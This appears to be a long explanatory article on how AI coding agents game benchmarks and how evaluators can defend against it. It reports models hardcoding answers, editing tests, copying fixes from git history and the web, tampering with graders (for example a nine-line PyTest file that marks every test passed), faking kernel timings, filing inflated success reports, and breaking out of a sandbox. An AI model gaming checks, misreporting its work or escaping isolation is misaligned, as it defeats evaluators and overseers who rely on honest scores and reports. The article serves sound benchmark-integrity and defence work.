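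Another patch is harder to judge. GPT-5 sped up an exponential function by storing its value for all 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers. The table covers inputs that no test uses, so by the standard suggested above it isn't hardcoding. The auditors still counted it as gaming, because the expert had made the underlying operation faster everywhere, while GPT-5 had replaced the public function with a shortcut for the kind of call that some tests made. Many programmers would agree with the auditors, though some would have used the table themselves.

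Disagreements like this make the 30% figure uncertain. Shetty and Jain tuned their detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which reveals false alarms but not the patches it missed. On *ImpossibleBench*, which was designed so that every pass would be an exploit, Claude models acting as judges caught 86% to 89% of exploits on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. One judge accepted an agent's claim that its wrong behaviour preserved "backward compatibility".

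### Models from 2026

Those detection and exploitation rates come from 2025 models, and current ones may not behave the same way. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, on building AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. In most tasks, the model building the agent saw two example cases, and six others were held out. Another model graded the results against written criteria, so this isn't a conformance suite, but the gap between scores on the visible and held-out cases means much the same as it would in one.

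Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged only 9.9 on the held-out cases. Wang and colleagues report stored answers for only one of the eleven. Fragility was a bigger problem. Of the 270 held-out runs of newly built agents that they traced, 58% failed basic checks, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time.

Five other tasks asked the builder to improve a working agent's score on an existing benchmark. Their visible and held-out scores are easier to compare because the cases came from the same pool, so neither set was harder by design. The builders' changes gained 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on held-out ones. Part of the difference is probably luck, since the evaluators kept whichever version had the best visible score, and the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. But Wang and colleagues found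 code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that looked for keywords and followed a prepared plan for each visible type of task. Its score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell 15.1 on the held-out ones.

In tasks that asked for new features in an existing agent, 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything had fitted code. These counts suggest that newer models still often write fitted code, but they aren't comparable with the percentages from *ImpossibleBench*, which measure something else. Single runs are also unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol built the same agent three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The standard error of a gap doesn't include this spread.

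### Did the agent only do as it was told?

If an agent is told to make the tests pass and its only feedback is passes and failures, the fault for gaming the tests may lie with whoever wrote the instruction. There is good evidence for this, since a change of wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the short conflicting problems.

But the words "pass all tests" don't account for much of that change. When the prompt dropped them and asked only that the agent follow the specification, GPT-5 and o3 still exploited more than 85% of the tasks. Telling the agent to stop when a test was wrong, and not to shape its code around that test, did help. Even then, o3 exploited a third of the short problems, and GPT-5 exploited more than half of the SWE-bench ones. Agents that edited the tests were disobeying an instruction, written in capital letters, not to do so.

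The best defence of the agents is that real specifications are often wrong. In an ordinary project the tests may be more up to date than the description, so trusting them may be a sensible guess. SWE-Bench Pro rewarded such guesses, for example in the task whose hidden test required two spaces where the instructions showed one. The defence is weaker for a conformance suite, because the specification has authority over the tests and a builder who finds a conflict should report it. GPT-5 and o3 mostly reported conflicts once they were given a way to, which suggests that much of their exploitation came from having no approved alternative.

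Better instructions don't stop every model from gaming the tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 a working data table written for React, a framework for building web pages. The agents had to rebuild it as a reusable library for Angular, another framework. In 12 of the 18 runs, they could run 222 tests but couldn't read the tests' code. The tests operated a demo page, because a library has to be on a page before anyone can test it.

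Eleven of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of these, the demo page had its own copy of at least one tested feature, and the library's version was unused or missing. Where an unused version existed, Ma and colleagues replaced it with code that did nothing, and the score stayed the same. Comparing scores on visible and held-out tests probably wouldn't reveal this, because the demo behaves correctly and should pass new tests of the same kind.

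In half of the 12 runs, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In all three of Claude's runs with that wording, the library contained every feature that Ma and colleagues checked. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in the two runs where it used the tests. In its third run, it never ran them and built a real library that scored 161. Three runs per condition is very few, but the wording clearly didn't affect both models the same way.

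Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, since the tests were fair and the agents passed them. The agents' final reports are harder to excuse. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had finished a table library and passed 222 tests, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file that contained no library. Wang and colleagues likewise found that 9 of 61 final reports claimed successes that the builder's own records contradicted. In one of the impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 broke its instructions by rewriting a test, but it said so in its summary, so the user could at least undo the change.

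## Answers leaked through names, files, histories and the network

An agent that hardcodes an expected outcome has to learn it first, usually by running a visible test. It doesn't need to run the test if it can read the outcome elsewhere, for example in a file that somebody forgot to remove. Sometimes it can also find a finished solution, and then it doesn't have to write the program.

Most leaked test outcomes help only with the test they belong to, but a copied solution also passes new tests. The table lists the usual places where answers leak and a fix for each.

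| Where the leak is | What usually escapes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| File names and folders | expected outcome | use neutral names, and keep the labels where only the harness can read them |
| Configuration and leftover files | expected outcome | copy in only the files the task needs |
| Version history | finished solution | delete everything later than the task's starting point |
| Package registries | finished solution | freeze the registry at the task's date, or install packages beforehand |
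| The open web | either | block the network, or allow a short list of sites |
| Other implementations | finished solution | remove them, and ask entrants where their code came from |

These repairs don't remove what a model remembers from its training data, which is a separate problem.

### Labels on the test files

The Lean Kernel Arena offers 237 of its 247 scored tests as a download. The 140 valid proofs are in a folder called good and the 97 invalid ones in a folder called bad. This lets developers run a new checker on each folder and see at once which answers are wrong. Nine of the invalid tests also have names ending in "-bad", such as nat-lit-add-bad.

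If a harness ran checkers on these folders and gave each checker the full path of the file, a program could look for the word "bad" in the folder name and get all 237 tests right without reading any proofs. The test names alone would help much less. The word "bad" appears in the names of 18 invalid tests and no valid ones, so a program that rejected only those 18 would pass 68.0% of the 247 tests, compared with 60.7% for a program that accepted everything.

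Held-out tests wouldn't expose the program that reads folder names if the organisers stored those tests in folders with the same names. The program would get them right too, and its held-out gap would be zero.

In the Lean Kernel Arena's discussion thread, Breitner described the contest as a "safe walled garden" in which the only question is whether a given text file is good or bad, so the intended input is the file's contents. It is unclear from his description whether a checker can also see the file's path. A program that cheats by reading the path therefore remains hypothetical, and there is no sign that any entrant does this. A simple version would also be easy to spot in the published timings, because it would execute hardly any instructions, while Nano-lean, the fastest entrant, executes about 378 billion on mathlib.

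File size is a weaker clue. The ten tests missing from the download are those over 10 MB, and all ten are valid proofs. A program that accepted every file over 10 MB without reading it would be right each time and would skip the longest computations in the suite. Adding a few large invalid proofs would fix this. Some of the smaller tests already come in valid and invalid pairs of nearly equal size. For example, str-lit-utf8 is 579.0 KB and its invalid counterpart is 578.7 KB.

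A harness can remove the labels by copying each test to the same neutral file name before running the checker and keeping the expected outcomes in a separate table. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), which describes how to package programming contest problems, similarly requires each submission to run in a directory that holds the submission's files and none of the test data. Neither measure stops a program with built-in answers from recognising a public test by its contents.

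### Leftover files

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of the US standards agency NIST that evaluates AI models. One of the benchmarks it uses is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. To solve a challenge, the agent has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string called the flag, then submit it.

NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that agents found a flag accidentally left in a task's configuration file. The harness may need such a file, but the agent doesn't, so the fix is to keep it off the agent's machine.

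All 14 models in CAISI's results also tried to guess flags from clues in the challenge, some of them on most attempts, but none succeeded. Guessing works far more often in a suite like the Arena's, where the answer is yes or no. Long secret strings also help organisers detect leaks, because an agent that submits the correct string without solving the challenge must have found it elsewhere.

Even an installed program can reveal that a fix exists. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing JSON. The organisers had set up the machine after jq's developers fixed the bug, so the installed copy worked correctly. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that somebody had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

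### Fixes in the version history

Benchmarks like SWE-bench take a real project back to just before its developers fixed a bug. The version-control system Git keeps every saved version, or commit, and going back to an old commit doesn't delete the later ones. Unless the organisers remove the later commits, an agent can search the history for words from the bug report and read the developers' fix.

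CAISI reviewed its records of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one attempt per model, and found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed commits from the project's future, including one that changed the tests for the bug it was working on. CAISI found no case in which the model viewed the fix itself.

In May 2026, the AI company Poolside reported a more serious case in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026). A model it was training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. The new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped, so Poolside read the transcripts and found the model searching the repository's history for fixes. Poolside then found the same flaw in Multi-SWE-bench and in SWE-PolyBench's setup code. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder form,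 because some version labels still pointed to later commits.

The startup Superconductor had the problem in a benchmark it built from its own code. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* reports an audit of 339 attempts at ten past changes to the company's product. In 49 attempts, or 14%, the agent retrieved the original solution. It reused the solution directly in 32 and relied on it in the other 17. Grok 4.5 retrieved the solution in 20 of its 30 attempts.

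Much of the ranking depended on this leak. After it was closed and the affected attempts were rerun, Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor, fell from first place to eighth. Superconductor sells such benchmarking, so it has a reason to publicise the problem, but its case shows that avoiding well-known public projects isn't enough if the agent can still reach the project's history.

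Evaluators can stop a project's Git history from leaking answers in two ways. Jain replaced the whole history with a single commit before giving the project to the agent, and restored the original history only for scoring. Rajendhran kept the commits from before the starting point and removed the later ones, along with every pointer to them. Rajendhran's method is more realistic, because engineers often read old commits to find out why a line of code is there. It is also easier to get wrong, because Git keeps such pointers in several places, as the labels in SWE-bench Multilingual show.

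### The web and package registries

Participants in the original competitions have posted walkthroughs of many Cybench challenges online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding its flag or walkthrough on the web, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice solved a task by reading a newer version of the code. CAISI checked every reported success by hand but warned that its search tool could have missed some cases.

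Those counts are small, but the effect can be larger where a benchmark's answers are online. NIST's *Background* says that the data company Scale AI caught models looking up the answers to test questions. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosted many of the benchmarks, and blocking the site lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

A package registry is a public store from which programmers install libraries. Agents often need one to get a project running, so organisers leave it open even when they block other sites. But if the task is to fix a bug in a library, the registry probably has a later release with the bug fixed. In CAISI's tests, o3 installed the latest release of a library and read its source code.

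Answers have also leaked in newer benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *Coding benchmarks for real-world software engineering* reports that agents consistently copied fixes from newer releases on the Python and JavaScript registries. Snorkel AI therefore removed five tasks from the score of its Senior SWE-bench. The benchmark's leaderboard includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but Snorkel AI doesn't say which models copied the fixes.

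Poolside found that when one source of answers was closed, the agents tried another. After Adams and colleagues cleaned the history, the agents looked for the project on GitHub, the site where most open-source code is kept. When Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives, a rival code-hosting site and package registries. Not all of these attempts succeeded, but Adams and colleagues still saw the agents' tendency to search so widely as a problem.

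### Cursor's audit

Jain's article reports the largest measurement so far of how much such lookups add to a score. He works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. Cursor had an AI auditor read Claude Opus 4.8's transcripts, produced at its maximum effort setting, for all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw each task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed.

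It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's history in 9%. One agent found a web page that displayed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained hidden test files and hardcoded the error message they expected.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and the internet mostly blocked. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

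The 63% figure is consistent with a fall of only 14 points. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks in the open environment, and it had looked up the fix on 63% of them, or about 401. It passed only about 103 fewer tasks in the sealed environment, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those 401 without looking up the fix. The agent seems to have searched because searching was easier, and not only when it was stuck. Discarding every success that involved a lookup would leave a score of about 32%, which would greatly underrate the model.

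Some of the lost tasks may also have been unfair. OpenAI's audit found SWE-Bench Pro tests that require details missing from the instructions. Even a very capable agent might fail such a task honestly, while an agent that found the developers' patch would have the missing details.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the leak changes how much progress there seems to have been:

| Model and setting | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop in points |
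|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

Opus 4.8 is 14.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the open environment but only 6.0 points ahead in the sealed one. More than half of the apparent improvement was therefore due to access that the sealed environment blocks. Jain ranks 18 combinations of model and setting. Between the open and sealed environments, Composer 2.5 falls from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rises from 15th to eighth.

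Cursor competes with the makers of most of these models. It also recommends benchmarks built from unpublished code and has one of its own, CursorBench, so it gains if people stop trusting the public ones. But it reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and a company would not invent that result to help sales.

Poolside's and Superconductor's findings support the general picture, since both companies saw agents use the same routes and saw scores or rankings change. They are also vendors, and neither measured Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, so their findings don't confirm the 63%. That figure depends on an AI auditor's reading of the transcripts and on the prompt, since Jain notes that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. By the time Jain wrote, SWE-bench's maintainers had also removed future commits from their copies of the tasks,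 but Cursor was using older copies. The fall from 87.1% to 73.0% is stronger evidence because it compares two sets of test results and doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of what the agent was doing.

### Other implementations of the same specification

A conformance task is harder to protect than a bug-fixing task. The fix for a particular bug is usually in one project, so organisers know what they have to hide. But the HTML standard, for example, has many public implementations in many programming languages, and an agent needs only one of them.

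Sometimes the implementation comes with the programming language. Python includes a JSON parser, so an agent asked to write one in Python could import the existing parser and add a few lines to match the required interface. This is called wrapping. The result would pass most of a JSON suite but would also have the original's faults. For example, Python's parser accepts `NaN` ("not a number") by default, although the JSON standard doesn't allow it.

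An agent can also copy another program's source code or translate it into a different language. Requiring a language with few libraries, as SWE-AGI does, makes it difficult to wrap an existing library but doesn't prevent translation. Held-out tests don't detect any of these methods.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows that the official kernel judged all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs correctly. A wrapper that passed its input to that kernel and repeated the answer would get the same results and rank 18th, just below the kernel itself. A wrapper around the fastest entrant would rank second. But a wrapper is useless as a second opinion because it repeats the mistakes of the checker it wraps. One around the official kernel would have accepted the false proof of July 2026, as the kernel did.

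The Lean Kernel Arena handles this partly by letting developers state where their code came from. Lean4lean's entry credits the official kernel, while the Arena's *Checker "kiota"* says that kiota's developer wrote it from scratch, not from nanoda. These are the developers' own statements, but anyone can compare the source code where it is public.

The 30 tests without an expected outcome can also help check whether one program copies another. Either answer is allowed, so programs written separately are more likely to disagree on them than programs that share code. The official kernel answers 28 of the 30. Vow-lean-kernel, the checker that an AI agent wrote, gives a different answer on eight of those 28, according to its results in the Lean Kernel Arena. It is therefore very unlikely to be a wrapper around the official kernel or a faithful translation of the current version.

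Agreement is much weaker evidence of copying. Kiota gives the official kernel's answer on nearly all of the 28, as one would expect from any developer who treats that kernel as the specification.

### Sealing the environment

The most thorough fix is to install everything the task needs, remove everything else and disconnect the machine. ProgramBench cuts off internet access, as Carlini did when his agents built the C compiler. This works best when the task is to write a program from a specification, because the agent can have the whole specification as a local file.

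Partial seals are more common and leave gaps. Cursor's sealed environment still allowed access to approved package registries so that projects could install their libraries. Snorkel AI's agents copied fixes through package registries, so the 73.0% may still be slightly too high. A registry that offers only releases from before the task's date would close the gap.

Software installed for other reasons can also leak answers. The fake C compiler that Codex built got its stored outputs from the machine's own copy of GCC. An organiser testing whether an agent can write a compiler should leave other compilers off the machine, or at least stop the agent from running them.

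Sealing the environment can also block legitimate work. Adams and colleagues point out that one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, requires a video from YouTube, and that their harness needed GitHub to set up the agent and score the results. Programmers also have good reasons to read a library's source code on GitHub. Part of the drop in scores in a sealed environment may therefore come from losing documentation rather than answers. Nobody has separated the two effects in Cursor's figures.

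Organisers who can't cut off network access can at least tell agents what isn't allowed. Poolside added a sentence to its prompts forbidding the use of online solutions to the task or copying from other parts of the project's history. Cheating fell measurably in early tests but didn't stop. Adams and colleagues still think the sentence is worth having, because nobody can then excuse an agent's cheating by saying the task was unclear.

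They also use AI judges to read transcripts, but the judges find only the kinds of cheating that someone has already described. Transcripts are still a good way to check whether agents can no longer get at the answers. After Superconductor cleaned the histories and blocked GitHub, Rajendhran audited the new attempts and found no use of later commits. Only two agents tried to download more history.

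The usual ways of sealing off a test assume that the agent won't attack them. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Rajendhran, they took the benchmark's solutions from the production database. METR, an evaluation group that investigated, thought the models were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. A test for agents that can do this has to withstand deliberate attacks as well as casual searching.

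### Is looking up a solution cheating?

A good engineer would check whether somebody had already fixed a bug before spending a day on it. The existing fix has been reviewed and used, so it may well be better than a new one. Rajendhran called the copied solutions in his audit "solid". From this point of view, an agent that finds an existing fix has done its job, and an evaluation that penalizes it is measuring something customers don't need.

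Some cases are hard to call cheating. In a Terminal-Bench task about reproducing an image, an agent searched for similar problems and found a small public program that had inspired the task but wasn't its solution. Adams and colleagues consider this kind of search a core engineering skill.

NIST disagrees. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator intended to measure, whether or not the agent broke a rule or knew it was doing something wrong. An engineer fixing a new bug can't read next month's commits, so a score earned by reading them doesn't predict how the agent will do on new bugs. Such scores are also unfair to models that keep to the intended task. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 by nearly 3 points in the open environment but loses by more than 4 in the sealed one.

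I think NIST is right about bug fixes, but its argument is weaker for conformance tasks. NIST judges this kind of contamination partly by whether the information would be available in the realistic setting. Someone fixing a bug wouldn't have future commits, but someone who needs an HTML parser today can consult html5ever, as Stenström's agent did. For that person, a score earned with open access is more realistic. It shows that an agent can deliver a conforming parser when good ones already exist, and the interesting questions are how much it cost and whether the licence allows the copying.

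The same score is weak evidence that the agent could implement a new specification, because it would have nothing to consult. Testing that ability requires a sealed environment, and preferably a specification that the model hasn't seen in training. Copying also defeats the purpose when the goal is a second, independent program, as with proof checkers, even if everybody agrees that the copying was honest.

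Jain advises deciding which behaviour to measure, designing the environment for it and publishing the conditions with the score. If the budget allows, running the suite both with and without access is better still, because the difference between the two scores shows how much the agent gained from access.

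## Tampering with the scoring and submitting stored answers

A sealed environment stops an agent from looking up answers while it works, but not from tampering with the harness that scores its work. It also doesn't restrict what people put into the agent beforehand or how they run the test.

### Three parties who can cheat

A leaderboard entry usually involves a language model, the developers who built the agent around it (its instructions, tools and supporting files), and the people who run the tests and submit the results. One company often does the last two jobs, but each job offers different ways to cheat.

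| Party | What it controls | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | what happens on the machine during a run | changing the recorded test results | keep the scoring out of its reach, and give the run zero |
| The agent's developers | what the agent brings to every run | storing solutions inside the agent | inspect the agent, and remove the entry |
| The submitters | how they set up the harness | lengthening the time limits | have the organisers rerun the entry with standard settings |

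If a model tampers with one run in 400, its developers may not know, and scoring that run zero is a reasonable response. Scoring single runs zero does little about an agent that contains stored solutions, because the same agent produced all the other runs. Isolation protects against tampering by the model, but submitters own the machine and can switch the isolation off.

### Four cases from Terminal-Bench

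All of this has happened on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. After several incidents, Terminal-Bench published a notice that lists four cases and distinguishes "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole, from "cheating", in which a submitter alters the benchmark to help an agent or gives the agent information about particular tasks.

OpenBlock's agent OB-1 accounts for two of them. In the first, described in Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OpenBlock gave every task 30 minutes, though most of the 80 tasks had a limit of five. This lengthened 75 limits, left two unchanged and shortened three. OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was against the rules, and the organisers believed it had acted in good faith. OpenBlock reran the tests with the standard limits and took first place again, so the extra time probably hadn't decided its rank.

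The time allowed can affect scores a great deal, though. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re ran the same OpenAI model in two agents on a later version of the benchmark. One agent scored up to 29.9 percentage points lower than the other, and allowing more time for each task closed the gap.

In the second case, OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions in the agent. *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) reports that the public package of the version that led the table in March contained recordings of successful runs on 48 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, with instructions for the agent to start by reading the one for its task. By its account, the package also added a random delay so that the runs wouldn't finish suspiciously fast. Monk Z works on a rival agent that had topped the same table, and so stood to gain from the exposure, but the organisers confirmed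 the stored solutions. They removed OB-1, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

Monk Z considers recording successful runs a normal way to debug an agent, and thinks a guide to a general kind of task would be defensible if the developers disclosed it. Monk Z objects to a recording of the exact task because it leaves the agent almost nothing to work out.

In the third case, the setup for QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's folder of tests to the machine where the agent worked. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its own automatic testing code for the submission. The organisers removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

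Responsibility is harder to assign to one party in the fourth case. ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions called AGENTS.md. According to the notice, the agent fetched the solution from the internet several times and put it in that file. The organisers gave those runs zero and left the entry up. The notice includes no explanation from ForgeCode.

In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues call the same case developer cheating. They examined 364 of the entry's logs and found that on two tasks the file clearly contained the exact graded answers. For every run whose log mentioned the file, they then substituted the result of the next-best entry using the same model. ForgeCode's pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would have moved it from first place to 14th. This correction may be too harsh, since it also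 throws out runs in which the file held only ordinary notes.

Under the organisers' definitions, the run should score zero if the model itself decided to search for the solution, but the entry should be removed if the developers designed the agent to do so. The finished file doesn't show which happened, so somebody has to read the agent's code and instructions. Outsiders can try, because ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter* describes the agent as open source.

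Under the new rules, submitters must supply a full log of every passing run. An AI judge reads every log, and submitters can dispute its findings. The organisers also promised to publish the judge so that people could check their entries before submitting. They already had automatic checks for altered settings, but they still rely on other people to report cheating.

What counts as cheating depends on the contest. In June 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) launched challenges in which an agent receives a large set of tests at the start and builds a whole codebase. Pilot's upload would not help there, but storing a finished codebase in the agent would help enormously.

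### A correct fix and an edited test

Models also interfere with tests when nobody has set them up to do so. *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests* (agnitripathi) describes a run on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of recent bugs from open-source projects. An agent had to fix a bug in conan, a package manager for C and C++. Its fix was correct, but it also edited a unit test that the benchmark uses for grading, so that the test agreed with its code. The harness restored the project's version of the test before grading, and the fix passed.

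The edit didn't affect the score, so it wasn't gaming by the definition used here. It may not even have been an attempt at gaming. Programmers often have to update tests when they change a program's behaviour, and the agent's edit may have been meant as the same kind of update.

The edit still matters because, if the fix had been wrong, the rewritten test would have hidden the fault from anyone who relied on that test. A company that uses the agent on its own code usually has no protected copy of the tests to restore. A benchmark could report such edits separately without changing the score, since the fix does work.

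Of eight runs by one agent that agnitripathi examined, four passed, and three of those included edits to test files. The sample is small, and the post promotes its author's own tool for grading logs. But NIST found similar edits by all five models compared in CAISI's logs from SWE-bench Verified. Some models changed expected outputs or skipped failing tests. NIST lists these edits under unsuccessful cheating because the SWE-bench Verified harness also restores the test files.

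### Grading on a clean machine

Restoring the tests is one part of a wider protection, which is to grade the program somewhere the agent has never been. For an HTML parser, this could work as follows:

1. The agent finishes and loses access to its machine.
2. The harness copies out the parser's source code and leaves everything else behind.
3. It builds the parser on a fresh machine with no network access.
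4. It gives the parser one input at a time and collects the tree that the parser prints. The parser has no permission to read the expected trees or write to the results.
5. A separate program, on a machine the parser can't reach, compares the trees and records the score.

The last two steps are necessary even on a clean machine, because grading runs the agent's code, and that code may have been written to attack the scoring.

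SWE-bench lacked that separation. Its harness restored the known test files, but it left new files in place and ran the tests alongside the agent's code. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a nine-line file that the testing program PyTest loads automatically. The file changed every recorded result to a pass, which gave a score of 100% with no bugs fixed.

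Many conformance suites are easier to protect, because a parser or proof checker only has to return an answer that another program can check. The COBOL compilers of the 1970s are an exception, since each one compiled the code that graded it. Tests that call functions inside a library are also hard to protect, because they normally run in the same process as the library, where its code can interfere with them.

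A harness that is protected from tampering can still measure the wrong thing. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a server, and one way to prove success is to make the server stop responding. NIST reports that GPT-4o instead sent the server endless data until it stopped responding. The harness accepted this because it wasn't designed to check how the server had failed.

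### An automated audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that looks for such weaknesses before anyone uses them. It directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark works, including every point where the scoring handles something an entrant could have changed. It then checks the benchmark for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers an entrant can access or an agent sharing a machine with its grader. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it to see what score the exploit gets.

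The exploit has to start the benchmark the official way, with an ordinary agent. It can use only information a model could see and actions a model could take during a run. Without these conditions, the audit would mostly show that people can cheat on machines they control.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits got almost full marks on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, their success rate was below 90%. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Because one flaw that affects the whole benchmark is enough for a perfect score, how many tasks a flaw affects matters more than the number of flaws.

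Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it found new exploits, and only four of the repairs had cut the success rate by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues argue that such flaws are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". If the grader runs on the agent's machine, blocking one file or command leaves many others that the agent can use to cheat.

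AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks that had responded best, went through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

Zero here means only that one attacker found no more exploits, and a stronger model might find some. Repairs can also make the harness so strict that it rejects honest work, so organisers should rerun known correct solutions after each change.

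The audit also doesn't measure how often agents use these flaws. The scores on nine benchmarks could have been close to 100% even if no model had ever cheated. There is separate evidence that models sometimes cheat unprompted. Wang and colleagues cite METR's observation that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet inspected the code running their programs and replaced parts of it. They also cite an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it, which is a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't edit them.

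### Guarding a contest for fast code

In speed contests, entrants can also tamper with the timing. In contests on the KernelBot platform, entrants write short, fast programs called kernels (unrelated to Lean's kernel) for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI. Each program must give the right output, and faster ones rank higher.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of code, lists tricks that AI agents used to get better times. Some agents replaced the function that measures elapsed time. Others exploited the fact that the harness times the same computation repeatedly, or calculated with less precision than the task required.

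*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a defence with three layers. The first is a set of fixed rules, initially written by experts, that look for known tricks in the submitted code. The second rejects times that are physically impossible. The third is an AI judge that can use tools to investigate a program. When the judge is highly confident that it has found a new trick, the finding becomes another fixed rule, so the contest doesn't have to repeat the investigation.

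The usual way to work out a physical limit is to ask how much work the chip must do. If a computation needs *W* arithmetic operations and has to move *B* bytes of data, and the chip can manage at most *P* operations and *M* bytes per second, then the time *t* must satisfy

*t* ≥ max(*W/P*, *B/M*).

The startup Wafer caught a faulty program this way. The program reportedly did about 34 billion operations in 0.020 milliseconds, or 1.7 quadrillion per second, far more than the chip could do at the numerical precision used. Its output was garbage, but it had passed the correctness test. The correct values were around 0.00006 and the test allowed errors of up to 0.001, so almost any small numbers would have passed.

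A physical limit should produce no false alarms if the organisers calculate it correctly and leave some margin. But it catches only impossible claims, so an entrant who makes a slow program look twice as fast will get past it if the false time is still above the limit.

In three contests for AMD chips, the share of submissions identified as hacks fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after the organisers introduced KernelGuard. These figures do not show what share of hacks KernelGuard detects, because both counts omit any trick that nobody recognised. Some entrants may have stopped cheating, while others may have learned to hide it. The figures also do not show how many honest programs KernelGuard flagged by mistake.

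### Automatic judges, human reviewers and reruns

Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 labelled logs from Terminal-Bench 2, measures how accurately a judge detects cheating in agents' logs. A judge built on the small model GPT-5.4-mini caught 466 of 467 cases of cheating through the agent or its setup and wrongly flagged none of 528 other logs. It caught 366 of 370 cases of cheating by the model itself and wrongly flagged two of 158 other logs.

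These results are excellent, but more than four-fifths of the logs contain some kind of cheating, and most came from one team that had already described the patterns to look for. In a real contest, most runs are probably honest. If a share *π* of runs involve cheating, and the judge flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the honest ones, the chance that a flagged run is really a cheat is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

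Suppose the model cheats in 1% of 10,000 runs. At Harbor's rates, the judge would flag 99 of the 100 cheating runs and about 125 honest ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The estimate of 125 is uncertain, since two false alarms in 158 logs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.15% to 4.5%.

In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* (aaronjohnson), a participant in a GPU coding challenge complains of false alarms from its AI judge. Because honest entrants can be wrongly flagged, Terminal-Bench's right of appeal serves a practical purpose.

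Judges also miss cheating. Stein and colleagues found nearly four times as many cases on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, as earlier audits had. Their system, Meerkat, groups similar logs and has an agent compare them, so it can detect behavior that looks suspicious only when it appears in many runs.

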